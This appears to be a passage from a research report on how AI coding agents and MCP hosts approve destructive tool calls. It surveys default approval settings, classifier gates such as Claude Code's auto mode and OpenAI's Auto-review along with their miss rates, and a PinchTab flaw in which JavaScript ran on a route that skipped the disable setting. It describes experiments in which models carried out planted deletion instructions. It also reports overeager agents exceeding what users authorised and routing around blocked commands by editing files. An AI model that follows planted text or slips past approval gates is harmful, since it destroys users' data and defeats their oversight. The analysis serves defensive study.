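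The use of language models to label the tools could be another weakness. Two people checked 60 tools without seeing the models' labels and agreed with the models on the tier of 58. They also agreed on whether a tool was destructive for 51 of the 56 tools they were sure about. The models had labelled the other five destructive, but the people considered their actions, such as renaming a project, reversible or harmless. Correcting for this would remove about 12% of the destructive tools. The models also assigned the right tier to all 24 tools in a test where the researchers had edited the code of most of them, and to all 30 servers written for testing. The paper is a preprint, but errors in the tiers are unlikely to explain a figure as high as 90%.

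Only 36 of the 1,000 repositories mention elicitation, and the researchers read all 36. In 19 of them, 168 tools ask a person by default before a destructive action. When the host can't relay the question, 38 of these tools refuse to run, 30 proceed, and 100 fall back on a flag that the model can set. So 130 of the 168 can still run without a person's answer.

### What hosts do by default

Yao and colleagues examined 41 popular open-source hosts (25 applications and 16 SDKs). An AI coding agent traced what happens to an ordinary MCP call in a fresh installation of each application, or in the simplest documented use of each SDK. A second agent from another company repeated the work for 20 of the hosts and reached the same result each time.

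Of the 41 hosts, 32 have no approval step by default. These are all 16 SDKs and 16 of the applications, including Cline, the chat application LibreChat and the workflow program n8n. Seven of the SDKs have an approval option that the developer can switch on. Seven applications ask before ordinary MCP calls, including Visual Studio Code and Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI. Codex uses the tool's annotations to decide whether to ask. Qwen Code, which began as a copy of Gemini CLI, replaced the approval prompt with a language model that judges the call. On the other 39 hosts, a destructiveHint makes no difference, because those that ask do so with or without it and the rest ignore it.

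These results cover calls to MCP servers, and a host may treat its built-in shell differently. LobeHub, for example, runs ordinary MCP deletions without asking the user but asks before running blacklisted shell commands. The results therefore don't establish that the 32 hosts run any shell command without asking.

*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) surveyed far more hosts in less depth. The researchers collected 1,723 applications from GitHub and had a language model label each one from up to 20 relevant files. Of the 1,714 they could classify, 638 (37.2%) have a step that holds a tool call until the user approves it. In a later sample of 30 applications, about 97% of the labels the researchers checked were correct.

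The 37.2% includes any application with an approval step, even if the step is off by default. The paper's example is the desktop application 5ire, which Yao and colleagues found doesn't ask for approval by default. If the classifications are accurate, at most 37.2% of these applications ask by default, and probably fewer. Among Yao's 25 applications, 8 (32%) ask by default.

A more common control in Majeed and colleagues' survey is a list of permitted servers or tools, which 77.2% of the applications have. A user can switch off a tool that deletes databases, but while the tool is on, the model can call it without further approval. One application in five has neither a list nor an approval step.

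*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more reassuring picture of coding agents. It rated ten security mechanisms in 40 products as they stood on 31 August 2026. It confirmed that 30 of the products have an auto-approve mode, which skips some or all confirmations, and the mode is off by default in 26 of those. Yet Yao and colleagues found no approval step for ordinary MCP calls in three of the 26 (Cline, Kilo Code and OpenCode).

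Both findings can be correct, because a product with auto-approve off may ask for confirmation of file changes and shell commands but not MCP calls. Zhu and colleagues' separate ratings for MCP permissions, "opt-in" for Cline and "unknown" for the other two, fit this explanation. Of the 400 ratings, 112 are unknown, including more than half of those for closed-source products. A user who reads that a product "asks for approval" still has to find out which actions the approval covers.

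### What happens when a tool meets a host

Whether a person is asked depends on both the server and the host. The table applies three of the tiers to four hosts in their default settings. Goose is an open-source agent, and the T4 tool in the table prompts the user through elicitation.

| | Visual Studio Code | Gemini CLI | Goose | Cline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host asks before the call | Yes | Yes | No | No |
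| Host relays the server's question | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| T1 tool | Host asks | Host asks | Runs unasked | Runs unasked |
| T3 tool | Both ask | Host asks | Server asks | Runs unasked |
| T4 tool | Both ask | Refused, even after the user approves | Server asks | Refused |

Yao and colleagues examined every such combination of their 269 destructive tools and 41 hosts, weighting each tool as before. With the 25 applications, 60.7% of the pairs run without any approval. The host prompts for approval in 31.9% and the server does in 2.9%. Most of the remaining pairs involve Qwen Code, where a model decides. With all 41 hosts, 74.9% of the pairs run without any approval.

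Because servers so rarely ask, the unapproved share is close to the share of hosts without an approval step, which is 16 of 25 applications (64%), and it changes with the choice of hosts. When the researchers added seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code, Claude Desktop and Cursor, the unapproved share fell from 60.7% to 47.5%. They coded these seven from the documentation because they couldn't read the source. The drop is almost exactly what would happen if none of the seven let a destructive call through unapproved (25 × 60.7 ÷ 32 = 47.4).

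The study counts pairs of products, so a host with millions of users weighs as much as one with a few thousand. It also covers only default settings, but a company may have turned on approval in its own application, and a user of Visual Studio Code may have turned off the prompts. For both reasons, neither 60.7% nor 47.5% is the chance that a given user's next deletion will go unapproved.

### Planted deletions in practice

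To check their reading of the code, Yao and colleagues ran seven of the hosts with a small test server that stores notes and has a tool for deleting them. They asked each agent to delete a note. OpenCode and four SDKs did so without asking the user for confirmation. When the tool required a confirmation flag, the model supplied it. Crush, a command-line coding agent, and Codex showed an approval window when a user was present, and cancelling it prevented the call. With no user present, Codex refused to make the call.

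The researchers then tested the four SDKs with planted text. The user asked the agent to list the notes and delete an old draft. The returned list included an instruction to delete the user's tax records as well, worded in one of four ways, such as a note from the account's owner or an error message. The researchers ran the test 240 times on each of five low-cost models.

Four of the five models carried out the planted deletion, in 479 of their 960 runs, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never did. Among those four, the count ranged from 10 of 240 runs for a small Gemma 4 model to 215 of 240 for GPT-4o mini. The choice of SDK mattered much less, with 105 to 126 deletions on each.

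All 180 attempted deletions succeeded on the server that only annotated its tool as destructive. When the tool required a flag, 172 of 175 attempts succeeded if the planted text mentioned the flag, and 127 of 169 succeeded if it didn't. In those 127 cases, the models filled in the flag because the tool's schema and refusal message both named it.

The rate of about one half is weak evidence about agents in general. The user had already asked for a deletion, which made a second one easy to add, and stronger models may resist such text better. The more useful result is that once a model tried to delete the tax records, an annotation never stopped it and a flag seldom did.

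Zhu and colleagues tested how an approval step affected six coding agents, all running the same model. They gave the agents two programming tasks with documents that presented harmful actions, such as emptying a queue of pending work, as part of the job. With auto-approve on, 95.6% of the possible harmful effects occurred, compared with 29.2% when a reviewer had to approve the agents' requests. The reviewer also hindered legitimate work, reducing the share of task requirements the agents met from 95.4% to 77.1%.

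The reviewer in this experiment was another language model, so the result doesn't show how well people would do. Review cut the rate of harmful effects from 100% to 3.3% in Gemini CLI, but only from 96.7% to 81.7% in Codex. An approval step can't stop an action that never triggers a request, or one that the reviewer wrongly approves, and the overall figures don't separate these two failures.

### Three ways to close the gap

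Yao and colleagues calculated how three changes would affect their pairs. The figures below are for the 25 applications. The last column covers tools that the rule-based program flagged but that were not destructive, so it measures unnecessary questions.

| Change | Destructive calls that run unapproved | Destructive calls refused because the server can't ask | Harmless flagged calls where the user is asked |
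|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays elicitation | 56.7% | 0% | 35.2% |
| Every host asks unless a tool's annotations mark it as safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool fails closed | 0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

The first change does little because most destructive tools never send a question for the host to relay. It would help the few servers that already send questions, including the one with the tool that deletes a database.

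The second works because a host would prompt the user about every tool not marked as read-only or non-destructive, including every T0 tool without annotations. The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools wrongly marked as safe. The figure is the same for the 25 applications and for all 41 hosts because it no longer depends on each host's default behaviour. Including the tools that the program failed to flag raises it to at least 10.6% across all hosts. False annotations are a separate problem, but a host could guard against some of them by skipping the prompt only for tools marked read-only.

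Codex already follows a similar rule. It asks the user unless a tool's annotations mark it as read-only and not destructive, or as non-destructive and confined to a closed system. The rule is therefore practical, but it would raise the share of harmless flagged pairs in which the user has to answer from 32.5% to 82.6%. Users would face more questions than these figures show, because the figures cover only tools the program had flagged as possibly dangerous. A weather tool without annotations would also prompt a question on every call, unless the user chose to allow it permanently. The study doesn't measure whether users would still read so many questions.

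The third change would remove every unapproved call, but most of the tools would stop working. With the applications, 71.0% of the destructive pairs would end in a refusal, because most hosts can't relay the question. Across all 41 hosts, the refusals would include 14.4% of pairs in which the host had asked and the user had said yes, because the server can't learn of that approval.

To avoid those refusals, Yao and colleagues propose letting a host declare that it obtains a person's approval. A fail-closed server could then act on calls from such a host and refuse only where nobody had been asked. The declaration could go in the host's capabilities, which every request now carries, according to the announcement of the July 2026 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026). However, a server could not check the claim, and a user who had told the host to always allow a tool would no longer be approving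 each call.

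## How reliable is the judgement that lets a command run?

When a host holds a command for approval, it can apply a rule, consult a second model or ask the user. Each of these judges can miss a harmful command and let it run, or raise a false alarm that stops a harmless command or interrupts the user about it. A judge that blocked everything would never miss, so a miss rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

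### Rules that match text

The most common rule is an allowlist of command prefixes. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Sema Code*, describe how their open-source coding agent uses one. The agent compares the start of a command, usually a program's name, with a list approved for the project. One line can join several commands, for example by passing the output of one program to the next, so the agent splits the line and checks every part. Let c₁ to cₚ be the parts, head(cᵢ) the start of part i, and W the allowlist. The line runs without a question only if

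head(cᵢ) ∈ W for every i from 1 to p.

Suppose W contains a program that lists files and another that searches text. A line that lists files and searches the result runs immediately, but one that lists files and then deletes one doesn't, because the deletion program isn't in W. If the agent checked only the start of the line, the deletion would run immediately too.

When part of a command line is not on the list, a language model first checks the line for known ways of hiding one command inside another. If it finds none, Sema Code asks the user whether to run the line. If it finds one, Sema Code adds a severe warning to the question or refuses the command. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the model can miss hidden commands and that the check adds the delay of one model call. They didn't benchmark the permission layer separately.

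A prefix identifies a program but not what the program will do. This matters most for interpreters such as Python, which run any code the caller supplies. A rule that allows every command starting with "python" therefore allows almost anything. Such rules are common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by June. It gives figures of 5% for rules that allow any command and another 43% for interpreter rules, but doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had the Python rule.

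Some browser tools use a weaker method and search the submitted JavaScript for forbidden words. Glama's *Execute JavaScript*, an entry in a directory of MCP servers, reproduces the source code of one such filter, from an unofficial Playwright server. Before running a script, the tool searches it for eight patterns, including ones for importing a module and reading the page's cookies, and refuses the script if it finds any. A list of forbidden words lets through anything its author didn't foresee, which an allowlist would block. This list covers only a little of what code can do in a logged-in page, and three of its patterns are for Node.js features that a web page normally lacks. The filter also ignores context. It would refuse a harmless script that searches a customs website for "import duties", because "import" followed by a space matches a pattern.

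Allowlists and word filters also err for the more general reason that a checker can interpret a command differently from the shell or JavaScript engine that runs it, and so may approve something other than what runs. Shells have intricate rules for quotation marks, variables and line breaks, and each program then interprets its own arguments. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) compared the checkers of eight coding agents with a real shell and found that every one allowed some commands whose effects broke the policy in force.

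### Claude Code's auto mode

Unlike a list of prefixes, a model can base its decision on a command's likely effect and what the user asked for. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier handles most approvals instead of the user. Anthropic made this mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published that March, explains which actions the classifier judges. Read-only tools run without a check, as do edits to files inside the project and commands that match the user's narrower allow rules. Auto mode suspends the rules it recognises as allowing arbitrary code, such as the Python rule. Other shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools go to the classifier.

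The classifier works in two stages. In the first, a model gives a one-word verdict without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the model rereads the same material, reasons step by step and gives the final verdict. Its instructions are to judge the real effect of a command, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier has to assess the script.

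The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. Anthropic removed the explanations because the agent could use them to talk the classifier into a bad decision, and the results because they can contain planted instructions. As a result, if the agent cancels a job by number, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or guessed it. Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts about the agent's environment, such as whether a code repository is public.

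After a block, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

Anthropic measured false alarms on its own employees' ordinary work, and misses on two sets of dangerous actions. In one set, the "overeager" actions, the agent was trying to help but exceeded what the user had authorised.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
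|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 generated attempts at data theft | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

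The 17% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 52 actions, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The set contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

An independent test produced much worse figures. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 requests for server administration in which the goal was clear but the permitted scope or risk was not. In carrying them out, the agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous ones. One reason was that 36.8% of the actions were edits to project files, which the classifier doesn't check. Among the 160 actions it did check, the classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and stopped 31.9% of the harmless ones.

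Ji and colleagues regard this as a different workload rather than a contradiction of Anthropic's figures. When Anthropic later tested auto mode on plainly dangerous commands, auto mode missed 11% of them. The miss rate therefore seems to depend heavily on how clearly the user's request settles what the agent may do. The classifier is least reliable on requests like "tidy this up", which people make all the time.

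Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to look for weaknesses in the classifier by inserting invented attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Some of the attacks came from a set that Anthropic never saw, so the improvement wasn't limited to attacks it had studied.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

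Codex has a similar system, but it applies only to actions that need to leave the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the agent keeps the same file and network limits, and a separate reviewer agent decides on requests to exceed them. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that the reviewer receives the planned action and recent context. It can approve even a high-risk action if the user has authorised it clearly enough.

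Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the workload with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

In tests on synthetic cases, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions caused by planted instructions. The second figure covers running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data. It drops to 90.2% when destructive deletions and tampering are included, although the team considers most of the additional misses too minor to block. OpenAI doesn't present the reviewer as a guarantee of security, and testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

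Anthropic commissioned a comparison of the two products from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 planted-instruction scenarios ten times each. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But without any safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. The absence of successful attacks in auto mode is therefore evidence about the models more than about the classifier, and it applies only to those scenarios. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the researcher Rehberger got past auto mode in most of a handful of trials in August.

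### What people approve

Anthropic reported in March that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. These rates alone don't show carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a perfect judge would approve them too. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval but only 3% of requests to run a single action, which is a better sign of carelessness because they seem to read the plans more closely.

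To measure directly how often people approve dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers who knew only that they were joining a coding study. At one point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). The refusal rate fell from about 17% when the command appeared early in a session to about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts, a decline known as approval fatigue.

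Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. Willison points out that it would have let the other 11% through. Human review would have added little protection, since the testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had no data of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than a developer whose database is at stake. Anthropic also published the study to support its decision to make auto mode the default. But a careful developer would still have to do far better than these testers to match the classifier on plainly dangerous commands.

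Anthropic found a smaller difference in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained severe harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and because users chose their own mode, the two groups may have been doing different work.

Research on web browsers suggests that people heed some warnings. *Alice in Warningland*, a 2013 field study by Akhawe and Felt, covered more than 25 million security warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users continued past a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and phishing (fake sites that steal passwords), a quarter of Chrome's, and a third of Firefox's warnings about insecure connections. A browser shows such a warning when it has found a specific problem, whereas a coding agent's prompt usually concerns an ordinary command.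 Prompts might get more attention if agents showed them only when something was probably wrong, but the study didn't test that.

### The action shown and the action executed

Even an attentive user can't judge a command correctly from a false description. In many coding agents, the agent itself writes the summary in the approval window, and an attacker who has taken control of the agent can make that summary misleading. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, proposes a separate requirement, "consent integrity", modelled on digital signatures, where the document on screen must match the document the person signs. It has four conditions:

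1. A trusted program outside the agent describes the action, working from the action itself.
2. The description includes every fact that matters for security, such as a network destination, a read of stored passwords or an irreversible deletion.
3. The agent can neither alter the approval window nor answer in it.
4. The approval covers only the action described, and no other action can run under it.

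Weng's prototype enforces the fourth condition with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the approved action. If the agent substitutes another action, the fingerprints differ and the program doesn't run it. The prototype doesn't implement the third condition. It also relies on the agent acting only through the trusted program, but doesn't enforce this.

No program can meet the second condition fully, because some commands are too complex or opaque to analyse. Weng accepts a weaker version, in which the program marks such commands as "uninspectable" and asks the user about them. A list of trusted tools limits the number of questions by letting some commands run without asking the user.

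Weng tested the prototype on two public collections. One documents 1,330 ways to abuse ordinary Unix programs, and the prototype let 10.0% run without a warning, every time through a tool on the trusted list. The other contains 28,798 examples of normal use. The prototype would have prompted the user about 95.9% of these and marked 87.0% as uninspectable, mostly because the tool wasn't on the list. A longer list would reduce the prompts but let more abuses through. Weng concludes that a program which only analyses commands before they run can't avoid this trade-off.

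A truthful description can also go out of date. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call*, a paper from a 2026 machine-learning workshop, calls this "stale consent". Suppose a user approves the deletion of all orders marked as tests, and a colleague mistakenly marks a real order as a test before the command runs. The command's text is unchanged, so its fingerprint still matches, but it now deletes the real order too. The paper's remedy starts with a trial run of risky actions, so that the user approves their effect instead of the tool call.

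Approving each step separately can also hide what the steps do together. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. The agent later sends the approved auditor a file with an unremarkable name. The file contains more than the totals, but nothing in the request to send it reveals this. The paper proposes keeping a record of where each file came from, independent of the agent's account, and showing the user the combined result.

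### Expected errors in 1,000 commands

For N commands, let q be the share that are harmful, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate. On average, N·q·m harmful commands will run, and the judge will stop or question N·(1 − q)·f harmless ones. For illustration, the table uses 1,000 commands, 10 of them harmful (q = 1%), but the true share will vary with the work and the agent.

| Judge and source of the rates | Harmful commands that run, of 10 | Harmless commands stopped or questioned, of 990 |
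|---|---|---|
| Weng's rule-based prototype | 1.0 | 949 |
| Auto mode, Anthropic's tests on real actions | 1.7 | 4 |
| Auto mode, ambiguous requests (Ji and colleagues) | 7.0 | 316 |
| Auto-review, OpenAI's tests | 1.0 | 9 |
| Paid testers | 8.6 | Not measured |

The rows come from different tests, so small differences between them mean little. The figure of 9 for Auto-review counts refusals of user-approved actions as false alarms, although some of those approvals may have been mistakes. The ambiguous-request figures for auto mode cover only actions that the classifier checked.

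Weng's prototype flags about as many harmful commands as the models do, but it asks a person to approve nearly every command. If that person performs like the paid testers, they will approve most of the harmful commands it flags.

The assumed share of harmful commands also affects how people will see the alarms. At 1%, auto mode with Anthropic's rates stops about eight harmful commands and four harmless ones. At 0.1%, it still stops four harmless commands but less than one harmful one, so roughly five in six alarms are false. Users may then start to override the alarms, even though the classifier's error rates are the same.

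### A gate for what the sandbox cannot handle

These error rates may matter less if a sandbox makes most of the 1,000 commands harmless, because the gate then needs to catch only the rare, damaging actions that require more access. OpenAI designed Auto-review on this principle and advises users who get too many reviews to adjust the sandbox first.

OpenAI's figures support the reply on workload. In its sample of 10,000 actions, 7.2% needed review. Under a strict rule that sent all of these to the user, the user would see 72 prompts per 1,000 actions instead of about 950. That is still more than the 50 prompts after which the paid testers caught only about 5% of dangerous commands. With the model as reviewer, only three actions in 10,000 led to a prompt for the user.

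The effect on safety depends on how many of the harmful commands the sandbox contains, which neither company reports. If all ten harmful commands in the example need to leave the sandbox, the reviewer still sees all ten and misses about one. If the sandbox safely contains five, the expected misses fall to about 0.5. Cutting reviews by 93% therefore doesn't cut misses by 93%. The most harmful actions, such as deleting a remote database or publishing private data, are also among the most likely to need access outside the sandbox.

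Some harmful actions are never reviewed because they happen inside the permitted boundary. In Ji and colleagues' test, the agent often edited a project file when the usual command for a job wasn't available, and auto mode let the edit through unchecked. On clean-up tasks, where this pattern was most pronounced, auto mode missed 92.9% of dangerous actions. Trębacz and colleagues likewise warn that a model can act inside the sandbox without review, including by sending requests to domains the user has already allowed.

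For rare, damaging actions, a miss rate of one in ten is still high. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Auto-review, however, asks the user only after the reviewer has refused an action, so the user never sees the actions it wrongly approved. Careful human review therefore requires a fixed rule that sends certain actions to a person whatever the model decides. Anthropic has added something close to this for data theft, which auto mode is never supposed to approve. A user who wants to send the data anyway has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. But the classifier still has to recognise the action as data theft, so the rule fails when the classifier misses it. A database role that can't delete tables is a firmer safeguard because it doesn't depend on a classifier.

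## Does switching the tool off in the settings work?

A setting that switches off a broad tool needs neither a classifier nor an attentive user. It works only if the tool is switched off and the program checks the setting on every path that can run code. For three releases in 2026, the browser-control program PinchTab did not check it on every path. Another such program, OpenClaw, leaves it to users to switch the tool off.

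### Removed, refused or narrowed

"Off" can mean several things. The most complete is removing the tool from the model's list of tools, so the model can't propose an ordinary call to it. For instance, when OpenClaw's whole browser tool is missing, OpenClaw tells users to expect an unknown command and an agent that reports the tool as unavailable. Hosts can also remove tools through lists of permitted tools, which Majeed and colleagues found in most applications. But if only the host hides a tool, the server will still run it for any other caller it accepts, which could include a shell command from the same agent.

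A program can instead leave the tool in the list and refuse the call. The model then wastes a turn on the attempt, but it learns from the error why the call was refused and can do the job with clicks. It may also look for another way to run the code. In Ji and colleagues' test of Claude Code, the agent often edited a file when the usual command for a job was missing, so blocking one way of running code does little if another is still available.

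A narrowed tool still works, but a setting limits what it can affect. A database server in read-only mode is an example.

OpenClaw refuses the call because its browser tool is a single tool with many actions, including running JavaScript. A host that allows or removes tools by name would have to remove the whole browser tool, so only a setting inside OpenClaw can disable JavaScript while keeping actions such as clicking.

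### Why the default matters

When few people change a setting, the default largely determines how many are exposed to the tool. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people install a program with such a setting and 50 of them ever change it. The tool ends up on for 950 people if it starts on, and for 50 if it starts off.

The default also affects whether people make a choice at all. If a tool is off by default, a person whose agent needs it will see a task fail and can find out which setting is responsible, but if a tool the agent never needs is on by default, nothing prompts the person to check.

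OpenClaw's *Browser configuration* lists browser.evaluateEnabled as true by default, so a new installation can run JavaScript in web pages. In PinchTab, a server that gives AI agents control of Chrome, security.allowEvaluate is false by default. PinchTab's *Security* lists uploads, downloads, live streaming of the page and macros as off by default too. It also separates two things that users easily confuse. A secret token controls who may call the server, and the settings control what those callers can do. With allowEvaluate on, anyone who holds the token can run JavaScript.

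An earlier flaw in PinchTab shows that keeping a feature off by default can protect users who don't know it is vulnerable. In versions up to 0.8.2, a web page could use the download feature to make the browser contact machines on the internal network. According to *CVE-2026-33081* (2026), an entry in a vulnerability database, an attack required the download setting to be on, and the real-world impact was limited because that setting is off by default.

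A default can also be so strict that users have to change it. By default, PinchTab lets the agent open only pages on the user's own computer, so almost anyone who wants to browse the web has to change the list of permitted sites. The quickest way is to add a wildcard that permits every site, which PinchTab warns defeats the purpose of the list. Users who permit a few sites by name keep most of the protection, but it is not known how many do this.

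| | OpenClaw | PinchTab |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | browser.evaluateEnabled | security.allowEvaluate |
| JavaScript in a new installation | On | Off |
| Response when off | Refuses the call and gives the reason | Refuses the call and gives the reason |
| Does the setting cover JavaScript in wait conditions? | Yes | Not in versions 0.8.3 to 0.8.5 |
| Sites the agent can open by default | Public sites, but not private networks | Only pages on the same computer |

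### What OpenClaw's setting covers

OpenClaw's configuration reference states that setting evaluateEnabled to false disables both evaluate and the wait option that takes code as its condition. Ordinary waits still work, so the agent can wait for a piece of text, a web address or a visible element.

Other defaults reduce the risk of leaving JavaScript on. OpenClaw normally uses its own browser profile, and the agent can use the user's signed-in browser only if the user opts in. While an action runs, and for a short time afterwards, OpenClaw also blocks page loads that break its network policy. But OpenClaw states that this is not a firewall, and it misses some background requests and page code that runs after the guarded period. Complete control of outgoing traffic requires separate isolation or a filtering proxy. Setting evaluateEnabled to false only stops the agent from adding its own code,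 and doesn't close these gaps because the page's own scripts still run.

The setting also doesn't protect everything the agent's code could have reached. OpenClaw has separate commands for reading and changing cookies and the page's storage, and the documentation links evaluateEnabled only to evaluate and the wait option. An agent that can use those commands could still read a login token, but it couldn't freely combine such steps inside the page or send requests as one of the page's own scripts.

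### The route that PinchTab didn't check

PinchTab also lets callers run JavaScript through its evaluate endpoint, or through a mode of its wait endpoint in which the caller writes the condition as code. *CVE-2026-33622 Detail*, an entry published on 26 March 2026 in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, reports that in versions 0.8.3 to 0.8.5 the evaluate endpoint blocked code when the allowEvaluate setting was off. The wait endpoint ran the caller's code without checking the setting, so a server could still run JavaScript even if its operator had disabled it or kept the safe default.

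The consequences depended on which pages were open. According to the advisory, reproduced in Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-33622*, an attacker could read and change an open page and act in any account logged in there. An attacker would have gained little from a tab showing a public news site.

GitHub, which registered the flaw, scored it 6.1 out of 10 (medium) under version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. GitLab's *CVE-2026-33622* (2026) gives it 7.6 (high) under version 3.1. Both scores are based on an attacker who already has high privileges, because a caller needs the server's token.

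Requiring authenticated access keeps out strangers on the network, but prompt injection can bypass that requirement when the caller is an agent, because the agent's own software holds the token. Instead of stealing the token, an attacker can plant text in a page. If the model follows the text, the agent makes an authenticated request on the attacker's behalf. The attack fails if the model ignores the text, and the list of permitted sites could also block it if the user had kept the list short. None of the advisories reports that anyone exploited the flaw this way.

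The release that fixed the flaw is harder to identify. When the advisory appeared, the developers had written a fix but not released it. OSV, an open vulnerability database, lists 0.8.5 as the last affected version in its record *CVE-2026-33622* (2026), last revised in August. But OSV generated that range from the original advisory, so it is weak evidence about later releases. Go's vulnerability database and GitLab list every version from 0.8.3 onwards as affected and give no fixed version. PinchTab had reached version 0.15.2 by August, according to the blog Bitdoze.

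A security scanner that uses Go's record would flag 0.15.2, while one that uses OSV's would not. The fix probably came soon after 0.8.5, since the developers had already written it. A user who needs to be sure can turn allowEvaluate off and check that the installed version refuses a harmless wait condition written as code.

### Attach the check to the capability

PinchTab's developers had attached the check to one endpoint, although running a caller's JavaScript is dangerous through any endpoint. It is safer to put the check inside the one function that runs the JavaScript, and to make every endpoint use that function. Developers who add an endpoint later then don't have to remember to add a check.

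With a check on each route, the risk grows with the number of routes. If a developer remembers the check with probability p, and omissions are independent, the chance that all n routes have it is

pⁿ.

If a tool can be reached by ten routes, and switching it off has a 95% chance of blocking each one independently, the chance that all ten are blocked is about 60%. These numbers are invented, but they show why careful programmers can still leave a route open.

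The advisory's own remedy is more modest. It recommends adding the missing check to the wait endpoint, keeping the waits that involve no code, and adding tests so that the endpoints stay consistent. The first step repairs only the known gap. The tests could do more if they covered every route that accepts code:

1. Turn the setting off and send a harmless function by each route. The program should refuse every one.
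2. With the setting still off, try the waits that take no code. They should work, or users will turn the setting back on to get them.
3. Turn the setting on and repeat the first step. The functions should now run. Otherwise, the earlier refusals may only mean that the test requests were faulty.

A hand-maintained list of routes will eventually miss a new one, so the test program should ideally get the list from the server.

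PinchTab's download flaw had a similar cause. The program checked the address the caller supplied, but the browser could then move on to unchecked addresses. GitLab's *CVE-2026-33081* recommends applying the same policy to every request the browser makes during a download. The developers fixed the flaw in 0.8.3, the first release in which the wait endpoint ignored allowEvaluate.

The wait tool in Playwright's MCP server accepts no code. It waits only for text to appear or disappear, or for a fixed time. Playwright directs users to browser_run_code_unsafe for conditions written in JavaScript. A host can therefore block code by disabling browser_run_code_unsafe and browser_evaluate by name, and still keep ordinary waits.

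Playwright advises enabling browser_run_code_unsafe only for trusted clients, but users need to look at the list of tools the server sends to the host to see whether their installation offers it. They should check that list after each update, because a new version can add or rename a tool. Playwright added "unsafe" to this tool's name, for example, so a rule that blocked the old name would not match the new one.

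### Playwright's file restrictions

Version 0.0.55 of Playwright's MCP server narrowed several tools at once with two default limits, according to the release notes republished in NewReleases' *microsoft/playwright-mcp v0.0.55*. The browser can no longer open addresses that point to files on the computer. The agent can upload files only from the workspace folders or, if none are configured, from the folder where the server started.

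These limits matter for an agent with narrow tools. Without them, planted text could lead it to open a private file in the browser as if it were a web page, or to attach the file to a form on a stranger's site.

The limits can't confine browser_run_code_unsafe in the same way, because that tool runs code in the server process, which has the user's rights. They apply to operations that pass through Playwright, including attaching files to a form, so some code would still be subject to them. But the program itself enforces the limits, not the operating system, so code running inside that program can bypass them if it can reach the file functions of Node.js. A user who wants the limits to hold has to remove the tool or put the whole server in a sandbox.

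A single setting, allowUnrestrictedFileAccess, lifts both limits. Someone who turns it on to upload a photograph from another folder also lets the agent open local files in the browser, possibly including stored passwords. Making the photograph's folder a workspace folder would also allow the upload, but would expose only that folder.

### Read-only modes for databases

A read-only mode, such as the one in Supabase's server, restricts a query tool without removing it. The model can still write any query, so the tool remains broad, but the queries can't change the database.

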